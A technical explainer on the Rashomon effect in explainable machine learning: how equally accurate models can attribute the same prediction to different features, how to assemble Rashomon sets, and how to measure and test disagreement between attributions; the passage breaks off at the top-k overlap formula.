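# Measuring how explanations differ across equally accurate models, and telling real disagreement from noise

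## Why equally accurate models can explain the same prediction differently

Explainable machine learning studies why trained models make their predictions. Its most common product is the *attribution*, a list of numbers showing how much each input feature contributed to one prediction. For example, a model that scores loan applications might use income, existing debt and length of credit history as features, and the attribution for a refused applicant might put most of the weight on debt. An *explainer* is a method that computes an attribution from a trained model and an input. The best known are SHAP and LIME.

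An attribution describes one trained model, but training could usually have produced others. A neural network starts from random weights, is trained on examples in random order, and often uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. The *training seed* is the number that fixes these random choices. Running the same code on the same data with a new seed produces a different network, usually with about the same accuracy, and an explainer may attribute the same prediction to different features in the two networks. Much simpler models have the same problem, which statisticians knew about before SHAP or LIME existed.

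### Breiman's observation and the Rashomon set

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, wrote that a class of functions often contains many different descriptions of the data with about the same minimum error rate. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film *Rashomon*, in which four people give very different accounts of the same violent incident.

Breiman's easiest example is linear regression. Suppose an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 possible subsets, and generally many of them fit within 1% of the best. He printed three possible equations of this sort. Only one variable appears in two of them, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other, and none appears in all three. He also mentioned in passing that he once trained a small neural network 100 times from random initial weights and found 32 distinct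 solutions with about equal test error. He gave too little detail for anyone to repeat this, but later controlled experiments point to the same conclusion.

The set of competing models now has a formal definition. Write F for the class of models under consideration, L(f) for the loss of model f (its error on data held out from training), and L_min for the lowest loss any model in F achieves. The *Rashomon set* at tolerance ε is then

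R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L_min + ε }

If the best model errs on 10% of cases and ε is 0.01, every model in F with an error of up to 11% belongs to the set. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) pointed out that a variable important to one well-performing model may be unimportant to another. They measure ε from a reference model that the analyst picks in advance, such as a flowchart already in use in an emergency room, rather than from the best model. If the reference model is weak, their definition admits models much less accurate than the best one.

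Nobody can list the whole Rashomon set for a neural network. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an *empirical Rashomon set*, built by training a pool of networks and keeping those within ε of the best one in the pool. This set includes only models that the chosen training procedure reaches. Models in either set may also give different predictions for the same input (predictive disagreement), but their explanations can differ even when their predictions are identical.

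### The smallest example

Suppose a dataset has the same income figure in two columns, feature 1 and feature 2, and the outcome to predict equals that figure. A linear model predicts it by multiplying feature 1 by a weight w1 and feature 2 by a weight w2, then adding the results. Since the two features are always equal, only the sum w1 + w2 affects the prediction. Any pair of weights that sums to 1 predicts perfectly, so all such pairs belong to the Rashomon set even at ε = 0.

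In a linear model, a feature's SHAP attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean (Thackshanaramana, 2026, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*). Suppose a feature has a mean of 1 and a value of 3 for a particular person. The model predicts 3 for that person and 1 on average, and SHAP divides the difference of 2 among the model's features.

| Weights (w1, w2) | Prediction | Attribution to feature 1 | Attribution to feature 2 | Prediction if someone sets feature 2 alone to 0 |
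|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Any two weights that sum to 1 fit the data equally well, even if one is negative. For example, weights of (3, −2) give attributions of 6 and −4, so one copy of the income figure appears to count strongly for the person and the other against.

In ordinary training, the random seed determines the split. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Because the columns are identical, each step changes both weights by the same amount, so the gap between them stays where the random initial weights put it. A run that starts at (0.8, −0.2) ends at (1, 0), while one that starts at (−0.2, 0.8) ends at (0, 1). The order of the training examples doesn't affect the split. An analyst could add a penalty on large squared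 weights, which would favour (0.5, 0.5), but that preference would come from the penalty.

Real networks show a similar pattern, at least on tabular data. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their initial weights, only in the order of the data, or only in the dropout. For pairs of networks that predicted the same class for the same input, they counted how many of the most important features the two attributions shared. On three tabular datasets, the attributions generally shared fewer of these features when the initial weights varied than when the data order or dropout did. On two image datasets, the source of randomness made much less difference. The image networks also had a different architecture, so the contrast may not be due to the type of data.

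Exact copies are an extreme case. Linear models with different coefficients can make mostly the same predictions without any copying, and *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) illustrates this with such a pair. Explanations can also differ because the models have different forms. If an outcome depends on education multiplied by experience, decision trees can represent the product, but a linear model has to approximate it by spreading weight over education, experience and whatever correlates with them. Thackshanaramana compared models across 24 datasets and reports that 35.4% of pairs with the same predictions had SHAP rankings that correlated below 0.5. He gives the example of a defendant whom two models both rate as high-risk, one mainly because of prior convictions and the other mainly because of age.

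He also argues that two tree-based models which agree on more and more data must end up with the same SHAP values. The duplicate feature seems to be a counterexample. If one tree splits only on feature 1 and another only on its copy, feature 2, they will agree on every example anyone collects, but their SHAP values will still give credit to different columns. The argument holds only if the models also agree on combinations of values that never occur in the data, which agreement on the data does not guarantee.

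### How the explainers work, and what can vary

An attribution depends on the model, the input and the explainer. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) hold the input fixed and ask what else changed between two attributions. If only the model changed, the difference may reflect the models. If only the explainer changed, the difference comes from what the two explainers measure. If neither changed, any difference comes from the explainer's random draws.

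SHAP applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It brings in the features one at a time and credits each with the change in the model's output when it enters, averaged over all possible orders; features that have not yet entered take values from other examples, the *background data*. The number of combinations doubles with every additional feature, so KernelSHAP, the version that works for any model, evaluates a random sample of them. (The formula for linear models is exact and needs no sampling.)

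LIME makes many randomly altered versions of the input and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. A second run uses different random alterations, so it can produce somewhat different attributions.

The plain gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one feature moves slightly and the others stay fixed. It takes one exact calculation per input, with no random sampling.

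Integrated Gradients averages the gradient of the model's output along a straight line from a baseline input, often all zeros, to the real input. It multiplies each feature's average gradient by the change in that feature, so that the contributions add up to the difference in output between the two inputs. In practice, a computer approximates the average using a finite number of steps. The result depends on the number of steps, but repeating the calculation with the same number gives the same result.

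Of these four, KernelSHAP and LIME draw random samples, and an *explainer seed* fixes the draws. Müller and colleagues found that repeated explanations of one model become more similar as the number of samples grows, and that some models need many more samples than others.

Besides adding randomness, an explainer can affect a comparison through the method it uses to assign credit. For the model with weights (1, 0), SHAP gave (2, 0), while the plain gradient gives (1, 0) and Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero gives (3, 0). One variant of SHAP fills in absent features only from examples that match the features already present. With duplicate columns, either one reveals the other, so whichever enters first gets the full credit of 2. Averaging over the two orders gives (1, 1) for every model in the table. The models would therefore appear to agree perfectly under this variant, even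 though they respond quite differently when someone changes feature 2 alone.

### Three tests of real disagreement

A difference between two attributions is real disagreement rather than noise if it reappears when the attributions are recomputed, persists across new data and new training runs, and matches a difference in how the models behave.

Recomputation is the easiest source of difference to check. An analyst explains the same model twice with different explainer seeds, and the difference between the two results is the *noise floor*. If the explanations of two models differ by no more than that, the difference may be only explainer noise. With a deterministic explainer the floor is zero, so any difference exceeds it, and exceeding it is weak evidence of real disagreement.

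For the retraining test, the analyst draws a fresh sample of data, trains again with new seeds, and checks whether the same difference appears. Breiman found that removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. Collecting many good models from one dataset does not remove this instability. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that existing importance measures were unstable under small changes to the data even when computed over a whole Rashomon set.

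The behavioural test changes the input to check what the attributions imply. If one model relies on feature 1 and the other on feature 2, some change should alter only one of the predictions. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) applies this idea to policies, models that choose a series of actions. Formal verification showed that its policies behaved identically in the original setting, although their attributions differed. When the conditions changed, their behaviour diverged. Attributions alone could not have established this, since Apicella and colleagues warn that low overlap between two attributions is not conclusive evidence of different causal mechanisms.

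The models with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) show why all three tests are necessary. Their difference repeats exactly on recomputation, and it shows in behaviour, because setting feature 2 to zero leaves one prediction at 3 and drops the other to 0. It fails on retraining, because new seeds split the weight differently. The difference is therefore a fact about these two models, and it matters to whoever runs them if the second column ever stops updating. But it isn't evidence about which column matters in the world, and no amount of data in which the columns always match could settle that. The *spread* of possible splits does recur on every round of retraining, and the analyst can infer from it that the data cannot separate the two features.

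### Who needs the answer

An auditor may approve a model based on its explanations, and the company may retrain it a month later. The auditor then has to know whether the explanation of one run holds for the next. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) warns that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set, and that another run could produce an equally valid model with a different internal structure. Müller and colleagues conclude that nobody should reuse one model's explanation for another in critical settings, however similar their performance. The auditor can retrain a given system to measure whether its explanations shift that much.

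Choosing among equally accurate models is harder for a scientist who uses a model to learn about causes, because the scientist cannot tell which of them, if any, resembles the process that generated the data. As Breiman put it, conclusions drawn from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism, not nature's. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts this and recommends studying causes with methods that do not depend on any single model.

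In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of model on credit data from FICO, the American credit-scoring company. Logistic regression reached 73.1% accuracy and a two-layer additive model 73.8%, a difference well within the variation between test samples. The researchers then scrambled one column at a time to see how much each model depended on it. Scrambling the column for how heavily applicants use revolving credit, such as credit cards, raised the logistic regression's loss by 23% but did not change the additive model's. These results are averages over many applicants, so they do not show what drove the prediction for any one person. Still, paying down a card balance could help a refused applicant whose lender uses the logistic regression but not one whose lender uses the additive model.

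## Assembling the models and deciding which are equally accurate

To compare explanations across a Rashomon set, an analyst needs models from it. The common method is to train one kind of model many times and keep the good ones:

1. Train a pool of models on the same data with the same code, giving each model its own training seed.
2. Choose a performance measure and a tolerance before looking at any scores.
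3. Score every model on held-out data and keep those within the tolerance of the best.
4. Run the kept models on a further set of inputs and record where their predictions differ.
5. Compare two models' attributions only on inputs for which both predict the same class.

The last step limits the comparison to inputs on which the models agree, because an attribution explains one output. If one model rejects a loan applicant and another accepts her, the two attributions explain different decisions and should differ. Apicella and colleagues apply the rule pair by pair, so two models that agree on an input are compared on it even if a third disagrees. A stricter rule uses only inputs on which all the kept models agree. Every pair is then compared on the same inputs, but these tend to be the easy ones, and with many models the rule can remove a large share of the data. Under either rule, the models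 can still differ in confidence. If one gives rejection a probability of 0.55 and another 0.95, SHAP divides a different total among the features for each model.

### Measuring predictive disagreement

Two measures describe how often the kept models disagree about the prediction itself. *Ambiguity* is the share of inputs on which at least two of them predict different classes:

Amb(R) = (inputs on which some pair of models in R disagrees) / (all inputs)

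*Pairwise disagreement* counts how many pairs disagree. With K kept models there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and for a single input x

d(x) = (pairs that predict different classes for x) / (K(K − 1)/2)

Averaged over all inputs, d is the chance that two randomly chosen models disagree on a randomly chosen input.

Ambiguity and pairwise disagreement can differ widely. Suppose 99 of 100 models refuse an applicant and one accepts her. She counts fully toward ambiguity, as she would if the models had split evenly. Her pairwise disagreement is 99 out of 4,950 pairs, or 2%, against about 51% for an even split. Adding models can also raise ambiguity but never lower it, because a verdict that is already split stays split whatever the new models predict. An analyst comparing a set of 20 models with a set of 90 should expect higher ambiguity in the larger set for this reason alone. Pairwise disagreement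 has no built-in tendency to rise with the number of models.

Both measures compare only the predicted classes, so they count probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 as disagreement, and 0.51 and 0.99 as agreement. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, object that this discards information about confidence. Their score for an input averages the predictions of a group of models, then combines the margin by which the average favours one answer with how much each model's prediction moves under small changes to the input's internal representation. They add that two small groups drawn from the same Rashomon set can give different averaged predictions, so averaging a handful of models does not remove the disagreement. However, groups of fairly modest size came close to matching the whole set in deciding which cases to send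 to a human reviewer.

Neither ambiguity nor pairwise disagreement uses the correct answers, so the inputs in step 4 need no labels. This helps when labelled data are scarce.

### Choosing the measure and the tolerance

The tolerance is the largest shortfall in performance that the people using the model would not mind. They have to choose it themselves because the data don't determine it. They also have to decide what counts as performance, and that decision can change which models qualify.

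The choice of accuracy condition can change which models count as equally accurate. In *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, Li, Barnard and Deng (2024) trained two kinds of neural network and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to solve quadratic equations from their coefficients. All three models qualify if the condition is an R² above 0.95, meaning that the model accounts for over 95% of the variance in the answers. If the condition is a mean absolute error of at most 0.03, the random forest does not qualify, because its error is 0.05.

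Researchers also write tolerances as either additive or multiplicative, and the two are easy to confuse. If the best model errs on 10% of cases, an additive tolerance of 0.05 admits models with error rates up to 15%, while a multiplicative tolerance of 0.05 admits them only up to 10.5%.

Some authors never state a tolerance. Rudin and colleagues place all seven of their FICO credit models in one Rashomon set, but the random forest scored 69.7% and the additive model 73.8%, so including both requires a tolerance of at least 4.1 points. Each score varied by two or three points across the ten test folds, but this doesn't show whether the gap is noise, because some folds may be harder for every model. To judge that, we need to know how much the difference between two models varies across folds, which separate error bars do not show.

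### How the test set distorts the selection

Suppose two models have the same true accuracy, meaning they would be right equally often on an unlimited supply of new cases, and that exactly one of them is right on 6% of cases. A test set of 1,000 cases then contains about 60 that only one model gets right, and each of these is equally likely to favor either model. The difference between their numbers of correct answers has a standard deviation of √60, or about 7.7 cases, so the standard error of the accuracy difference is about 0.77 percentage points.

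If exactly one of two equally accurate models is right on a share p of the n test cases, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is √(p/n). With two classes, p is the rate at which the models disagree, because one of them must be right whenever they disagree. With more classes, p can be smaller than that rate, because the models may give different wrong answers.

Suppose a pool contains 100 models with the same true accuracy. The standard deviation of 0.77 points for the difference between two models includes chance variation from both, so each model's score varies around the pool average with a standard deviation of 0.77/√2, or 0.55 points. If these deviations are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 100 scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations, or about 1.4 points, above the mean. A tolerance of 1 point below that top score keeps only models that score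 at least 0.4 points above the mean, which is about a quarter of the pool. The analyst discards the other three quarters even though they are just as accurate.

The share of models kept depends on the size of the pool, because chance raises the top score more in a larger pool. Under the same assumptions, a 1-point tolerance keeps about 60% of a pool of ten and less than 10% of a pool of a thousand. The size of the test set matters even more. With 10,000 cases instead of 1,000, the standard deviation of a score falls to 0.17 points, the top score is only 0.4 points above the mean, and the same tolerance keeps nearly all of the pool. Real models are not exactly equally accurate or fully independent, so these figures are only a guide to the size of the effect.

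Losing three quarters of the pool may do little harm to the study of explanations. If all the models are truly equally accurate and their luck on the test set is unrelated to which features they use, the survivors are a random sample of the pool, and the analyst loses only precision. The harm is greater for anyone who treats the number of surviving models as a property of the problem, because a small Rashomon set may mean that the data allow few good models or only that the test set was small.

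### Tolerance or statistical equivalence

An alternative is to require statistical evidence that a model is as good as a reference. Keeping every model whose accuracy does not differ *significantly* from the reference lets in less accurate models when the test set is small. With 100 test cases and the same 6%, the standard error is about 2.4 points, so a model that scores 4.8 points below the reference would still pass.

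In an equivalence test, the analyst assumes that a model and the reference differ in accuracy unless the data show otherwise. The analyst first chooses a tolerance, then computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy, and keeps the model only if the whole interval lies within that tolerance of zero. With 1,000 cases the interval extends about 1.3 points each way, so at a tolerance of 1 point even a model that scored exactly the same as the reference would fail. At that tolerance, the test set would need about 5,100 cases for a model with the same true accuracy as the reference to pass 80% of the time.

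On a small test set, selection by tolerance chooses models partly by luck, while the equivalence test keeps none. The second failure is easier to notice, and the analyst then needs either to collect more cases or to accept a wider tolerance. With 10,000 cases or more and a 1-point tolerance, the two methods would usually keep similar models.

The pool's top scorer should not be the reference model, because its score is partly due to luck. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici fix a reference model in advance, which avoids this problem as long as the analyst does not choose that model for its score on the same test data.

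Whichever rule the analyst uses, the data for selecting models should be separate from the data for measuring how they differ. In the example above, the surviving quarter of models scores about 0.7 points above the pool average on the selection data and no better than average on fresh data. These models survived because they were right on borderline cases in the selection data, and models that are right on the same cases also agree on them. Measuring disagreement on the selection data will therefore tend to understate it. The analyst can use the labelled cases for selection, which requires labels, and measure disagreement on unlabelled inputs.

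### An experiment with one source of randomness at a time

Apicella and colleagues followed most of this procedure in a study they have submitted for peer review. They asked which part of the randomness in training makes equally accurate networks differ. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on three tabular datasets: ISOLET (617 features from recordings of spoken letters), Optical Digits (64 features from small images of handwritten numerals) and Waveform (21 features and three classes). For the image datasets CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, they trained ResNet-20, a convolutional network.

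For every dataset they built four kinds of pool, each with 100 networks. Three kinds varied only the initial weights, only the data order or only the dropout, and the fourth varied all three together, as in ordinary training. They repeated this with four batch sizes (the number of examples the network processes between weight updates), which makes 80 pools and 8,000 networks. They tried ten tolerances between 0.1 and 3 points.

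Mean test accuracy was about 86% on ISOLET, 96% on Optical Digits, 84% on Waveform, 86% on CIFAR-10 and 93% on Fashion-MNIST. It differed little between the kinds of pool, but the spread within a pool varied more. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy in percentage points, as a range over the four batch sizes.

| What varied | ISOLET | Optical Digits | Waveform | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
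|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 1.6–1.8 | 0.4–0.6 | 1.1–1.3 | 0.3–0.5 | 0.2 |
| Data order | 0.9–1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9–1.2 | 0.3–0.4 | 0.2 |
| Dropout | 0.8–1.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3–0.4 | 0.2 |
| All three | 1.5–1.8 | 0.5–0.6 | 1.1–1.2 | 0.3–0.5 | 0.2–0.3 |

On ISOLET and Optical Digits, changing the initial weights spread the accuracies much more than the other two sources did. The difference was slight on Waveform and almost none on the images.

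Some of this spread comes from chance in which cases are in the test set, and the formula above indicates roughly how much. For chance alone to produce a standard deviation of 1.1 points on Waveform's 1,000 test cases, two networks would have to differ in correctness on about 24% of cases, close to the 27% expected if their errors were independent. That is implausible for networks trained on the same data, so many of the Waveform networks probably do differ in true accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, which has 10,000 test cases, chance alone would produce the observed spread of 0.2 points if two networks differed in correctness on about 8% of cases, so those networks may be practically equal in accuracy.

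The spread largely determines how many networks qualify. On the tabular datasets, the Rashomon sets were generally smallest when the initial weights varied and largest when the data order varied. On Fashion-MNIST, almost the whole pool qualified even at small tolerances, whichever source varied.

To check whether 100 networks were enough, Apicella and colleagues drew 500 random resamples of various sizes from each pool and recalculated the share of networks within the tolerance. The figures below are in percentage points.

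| Networks in the resample | Standard deviation of the share, median | Standard deviation of the share, 75th percentile | Difference from the full pool, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.7 | 17.0 | 14.3 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 8.2 |
| 30 | 6.2 | 11.8 | 5.4 |
| 50 | 4.6 | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| 75 | 3.8 | 7.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 1.2 |

With ten networks, the share was typically 14 percentage points away from the value for the full pool, so comparing five or ten seeds reveals little about the size of a Rashomon set. The last column has to shrink towards zero as the number of networks approaches 100, because it measures distance from the value for all 100. It does not show what a pool of 1,000 would give, and the share may keep falling as the pool grows, as the calculation with equal models showed. The check also covers only the size of the set. Apicella and colleagues warn that 100 models may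 not be enough for other measures, and the table does not show how many an analyst needs for a stable estimate of attribution overlap.

Predictive disagreement did not rise with the size of the set. On the tabular datasets, varying the initial weights gave the smallest sets but the highest ambiguity. Since ambiguity rises with the number of models, smaller sets would be expected to show less of it, which makes this result more convincing. When all three sources varied together, ambiguity was close to its level for initial weights alone. On CIFAR-10 it reached about 50%, so for about half the images at least one network's prediction differed from the others. On Fashion-MNIST it usually stayed below 20%. In several of the datasets, all the models agreed on most inputs, and a small group of inputs accounted for most of the disagreement.

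They then compared attributions from four explainers: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation. Occlusion covers part of the input and records how the output changes. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation starts from the output and passes it back through the network, dividing it among the units of each layer until it reaches the input features. They measured agreement by top-k overlap, the share of the k most important features that two attributions have in common, with k set to 5%, 10%, 20% or 25% of the features.

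On the tabular data, varying the initial weights generally lowered the overlap most, and pools in which everything varied looked much like those in which only the initial weights varied. This pattern broadly held for all four explainers and all four values of k. A company could therefore make its explanations more stable from one retraining to the next by always using the same initial weights. The explanations would be no better supported, because the initial weights are arbitrary and a different choice would have led to different explanations.

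On the images, the source of randomness made less difference, and widening the tolerance hardly changed the overlap. Apicella and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that convolutional networks learn similar basic visual features whatever their starting point. They could not test this with their experiment because the tabular and image networks had different architectures. Training both architectures on the same datasets would separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data.

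The study also has the bias described above, because it used the same test set to select networks and to measure how they differ. Whenever it kept the initial weights fixed, it took them from seed 0, so the results for data order and dropout describe only networks that started from those weights. On Waveform, that starting point seems to have led to slightly lower accuracy, as those pools averaged between 83.2% and 83.9%, compared with 84.0% to 84.5% when the initial weights varied. Other starting points might give higher or lower overlap. The study also reports no noise floor. Its explainers are deterministic once their settings are fixed, so the floor should be zero. But someone has to choose those settings, such as what Occlusion covers the input with, and the study did not compare their effect with that of a new training seed.

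### Training by seed and searching the set

An auditor who wants to know whether next month's retrained model will have a similar explanation should train models with different random seeds, since the retraining will use a new seed. The auditor may not even need to select models by accuracy. If the company deploys whatever the training run produces, the auditor should keep every model.

A scientist who wants to know what the data rule out has to search the model class. Even if 100 trained networks all rely on feature 1, there may be equally accurate models that ignore it and that this training procedure never reaches. A search can find such models or show that there are none. It shows which models fall within the accuracy tolerance, but not how often training would produce them.

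For small decision trees, the search can be exhaustive. According to Rudin and colleagues, TreeFARMS (2022) was the first algorithm to find all the good models in a nontrivial class. Later algorithms find all or nearly all the good models for scoring systems and for additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each feature. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) cite a count of about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth 4 with only 20 yes-or-no features, and an estimate that even generous Rashomon sets make up around 10⁻³⁷ percent of the models in their class.

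These algorithms score a tree by the share of training cases it gets wrong plus a penalty for each leaf, an end point where the tree makes a prediction. With a penalty of 0.02, an additional leaf worsens the score unless it corrects at least 2% of the training cases. In their experiments, Heile and colleagues include a tree if its score is at most 3% higher than the lowest, so if the best tree scores 0.300, the limit is 0.309. Because the score comes from the training data, an analyst who wants trees that are equally accurate on new cases still has to check them on held-out data.

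PRAXIS, the algorithm that Heile and colleagues introduce, avoids most of the search by estimating early which branches cannot meet the limit. At the root of the tree, it tries every possible split and uses a fast method to build and score a reasonably good subtree on each side. If the two scores add up to more than the limit, PRAXIS drops the split and everything below it. Otherwise it repeats the procedure within each side, setting the left side's limit to the total limit minus the right side's estimated score. When it finds a better subtree on one side, it raises the other side's limit by the improvement in score and searches that side again. Every tree it returns meets the limit, but it can miss some good trees because an estimate that is too high can make it drop the branch that contains them.

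On 22 datasets for which exact enumeration was possible, PRAXIS recovered on average at least 98% of the Rashomon set, and often all of it. On a customer-churn dataset with 472 yes-or-no features, PRAXIS took 35 seconds. SORTeD, an exact algorithm, took more than 34 hours, and TreeFARMS did not finish within the limits of 90 hours and 200 gigabytes of memory. An analyst with an ordinary tabular dataset can now examine nearly every good tree up to depth 5, if the features are in yes-or-no form.

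Heile and colleagues also tested a less computationally intensive alternative, similar to retraining with different random seeds. They repeatedly resampled the data and fitted one tree to each resample, continuing for as long as PRAXIS had run. On four large datasets, this found none or only a small fraction of the estimated Rashomon set. The two earlier papers on exact enumeration had also found that resampling misses many members. Retraining can therefore miss most of a Rashomon set, at least for trees. Even if the retrained models give similar explanations, other models within the tolerance may give different ones.

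Many of the trees in a full list are close variants of one another. If 80% of them use a feature, this may be because there are many ways of writing nearly the same tree around that feature. The highest and lowest importance of a feature across the list are safer to report than the percentage of trees that use it. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici call this range *model class reliance*.

Nobody can enumerate neural networks, so researchers sample them. Li, Barnard and Deng (2026), in *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, propose a sampler that works with any trained model, and Li and colleagues set out the steps in their 2024 preprint. The sampler leaves the reference model unchanged and applies a small transformation to one feature's values before they enter it. Each setting of the transformation counts as a new model. In a linear model, for instance, multiplying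 a feature by 1.1 is equivalent to multiplying its weight by 1.1. The sampler changes one feature in steps, using subgradients (a generalisation of the gradient to functions with corners) to choose the direction. It records the models along the way until the loss reaches the tolerance, then repeats the process for the next feature.

Two numbers summarise the result. The *Search Efficiency Ratio* is the number of models within the tolerance divided by the number examined. The sampler scores 1 by design because it stops at the limit. Training by seed scores the share of models that pass selection, which would be about a quarter for the 100 equal models above. The *Functional Explanation Range* is the difference between each feature's highest and lowest importance across the sampled models, summed over all features. If one feature's importance runs from 0.02 to 0.10 and another's from 0 to 0.05,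 the range is 0.13. As in the FICO example, importance is the rise in loss after scrambling a feature, so the range does not describe any single prediction.

Li, Barnard and Deng report that their sampler matched or exceeded the range of exhaustive methods such as TreeFARMS with up to about 100 times fewer models. In the preprint, however, TreeFARMS had the widest range for single features, with the sampler second, while the sampler had the widest range for interactions between features. In the same comparison, most of the 200 networks retrained from random initial weights fell outside the tolerance. A wide range is not always better, because it depends only on extremes. One odd model can stretch it, and the range does not show how unusual that model is.

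The sampler can also miss equally accurate models, as the duplicated income column from the previous section shows. Suppose the reference model has weights (1, 0), so it uses feature 1 and ignores its copy, feature 2. Changing feature 2 before it enters the model has no effect, because its weight is zero, and changing feature 1 only makes the predictions worse. The sampler therefore never reaches the model with weights (0, 1), which is equally accurate but gives the opposite explanation. Training with a few different seeds would quickly find models that use the second column. An analyst who uses the sampler on correlated features should start it from several reference models.

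The choice of reference loss matters again when comparing different kinds of model. Li and colleagues measured all their methods against the lowest loss that any of them achieved, which in the case they describe came from a neural network. Some of the trees from TreeFARMS therefore fell outside the Rashomon set, although each was nearly as good as the best possible tree. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) searches several model classes and their settings at once, with an algorithm that uses the results from each trained model to choose the next one to try. Its analysis of how feature importance varies between classes casts doubt on the common practice of interpreting a dataset through one class alone. A feature that every good tree needs may be unnecessary in a good linear model, and even a complete enumeration of the good trees would not show this.

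## Choosing a measure of difference between explanations

Once an analyst has a set of equally accurate models and an attribution from each, comparing two models means comparing two lists of numbers. There are many ways to do this, and they can give opposite answers. Suppose three models refuse the same loan applicant, and an explainer attributes the refusal to debt, income, length of credit history and age, in that order:

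A = (0.40, 0.30, 0.05, 0.04)

B = (0.41, 0.29, 0.04, 0.05)

C = (0.30, 0.40, 0.05, 0.04)

Explanation B differs from explanation A by only 0.01 on each feature, while C swaps A's values for debt and income. Whether B or C is further from A depends on how someone will use the explanation. If the lender sends the applicant the three main reasons for the refusal, A and C give the same three, but B replaces credit history with age. If the applicant wants to know what to fix first, debt ranks first in A and B, but income ranks first in C.

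Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies about when they consider two explanations to disagree. Of these, 84% counted a different set of top features as disagreement, 76% a different sign on a top feature, 72% a different order among the top features, and 64% a different order between particular features they cared about, such as salary and credit score. Almost all (96%) said the raw values were not comparable. But they were discussing different explainers applied to one model, and LIME's coefficients and SHAP's shares of a prediction are different quantities. This objection mostly doesn't apply when one explainer is applied to several models, because the values have the same units.

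### Measures of amount

In the formulas below, a and b are two attributions for the same input, and d is the number of features. *Euclidean distance* is the ordinary straight-line distance between them:

D(a, b) = √( Σ (a_i − b_i)² )

The Euclidean distance is 0.02 between A and B and 0.14 between A and C. This measure suits an analyst who cares about the amounts, for example when attributions are in percentage points of predicted risk. It barely changes when two nearly equal features swap places, but it depends heavily on scale. Suppose one model attributes 0.03 to debt and 0.02 to income, and a more confident model attributes 0.27 and 0.18. Both divide the credit 60 to 40, but the distance between them is 0.29, about twice that between A and C. Euclidean distance also grows with the number of features. A difference of 0.01 on each of four features gives 0.02, and the same difference on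 each of 400 features gives 0.2, so comparisons across datasets should at least divide by √d, where d is the number of features.

*Cosine distance* removes the effect of overall scale:

1 − Σ a_i b_i / ( √(Σ a_i²) · √(Σ b_i²) )

Cosine distance is 0 when one attribution is a positive multiple of the other, as in the 60-to-40 example, 1 when they are at right angles, and 2 when they point in opposite directions. If an analyst scales both attributions to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance between them is twice the cosine distance, so the analyst has in effect chosen cosine distance.

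Features with the largest attributions dominate cosine similarity, so it can stay near 1 while features with smaller attributions change rank. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of systems that detect intrusions into networks of connected devices, measured how much attributions moved when the input changed slightly. For one model, the cosine similarity between the attributions was 0.997, which on its own would make the explanations look practically identical. But the median Jaccard similarity of the top five features (the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either) was only 0.67, the value when the two sets share four of their five features.

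### Measures of order

*Spearman's rank correlation* replaces each attribution by its rank. If feature i has rank r_i in one explanation and s_i in the other, and there are no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ (r_i − s_i)² / ( d (d² − 1) )

It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. *Kendall's rank correlation* counts pairs of features instead:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / ( d (d − 1)/2 )

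Kendall's τ is easier to interpret because, without ties, (1 + τ)/2 is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. A τ of 0.6 means that the explanations order 80% of pairs the same way. Krishna and colleagues call this share *pairwise rank agreement* and let the user choose which features to include. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) uses all features.

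Spearman's and Kendall's correlations treat a swap at the bottom of a ranking the same as a swap at the top. For example, if ranking B swaps the third and fourth features of a four-feature ranking A, and ranking C swaps the first and second, then B and C each have a Spearman correlation of 0.8 with A and a Kendall correlation of 0.67.

This becomes a serious problem when there are many features, because most of them usually have attributions near zero and their order means little. Suppose two models with 100 features agree exactly on the five that matter, and the other 95 have tiny attributions in random order. Spearman's correlation is then only about 0.14 on average. Rank correlation over all features therefore works best when there are few features and each one matters.

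### Measures of the top features

*Top-k overlap* avoids the long tail by comparing only the k most important features. If T_k(a) is the set of the top k in explanation a, then

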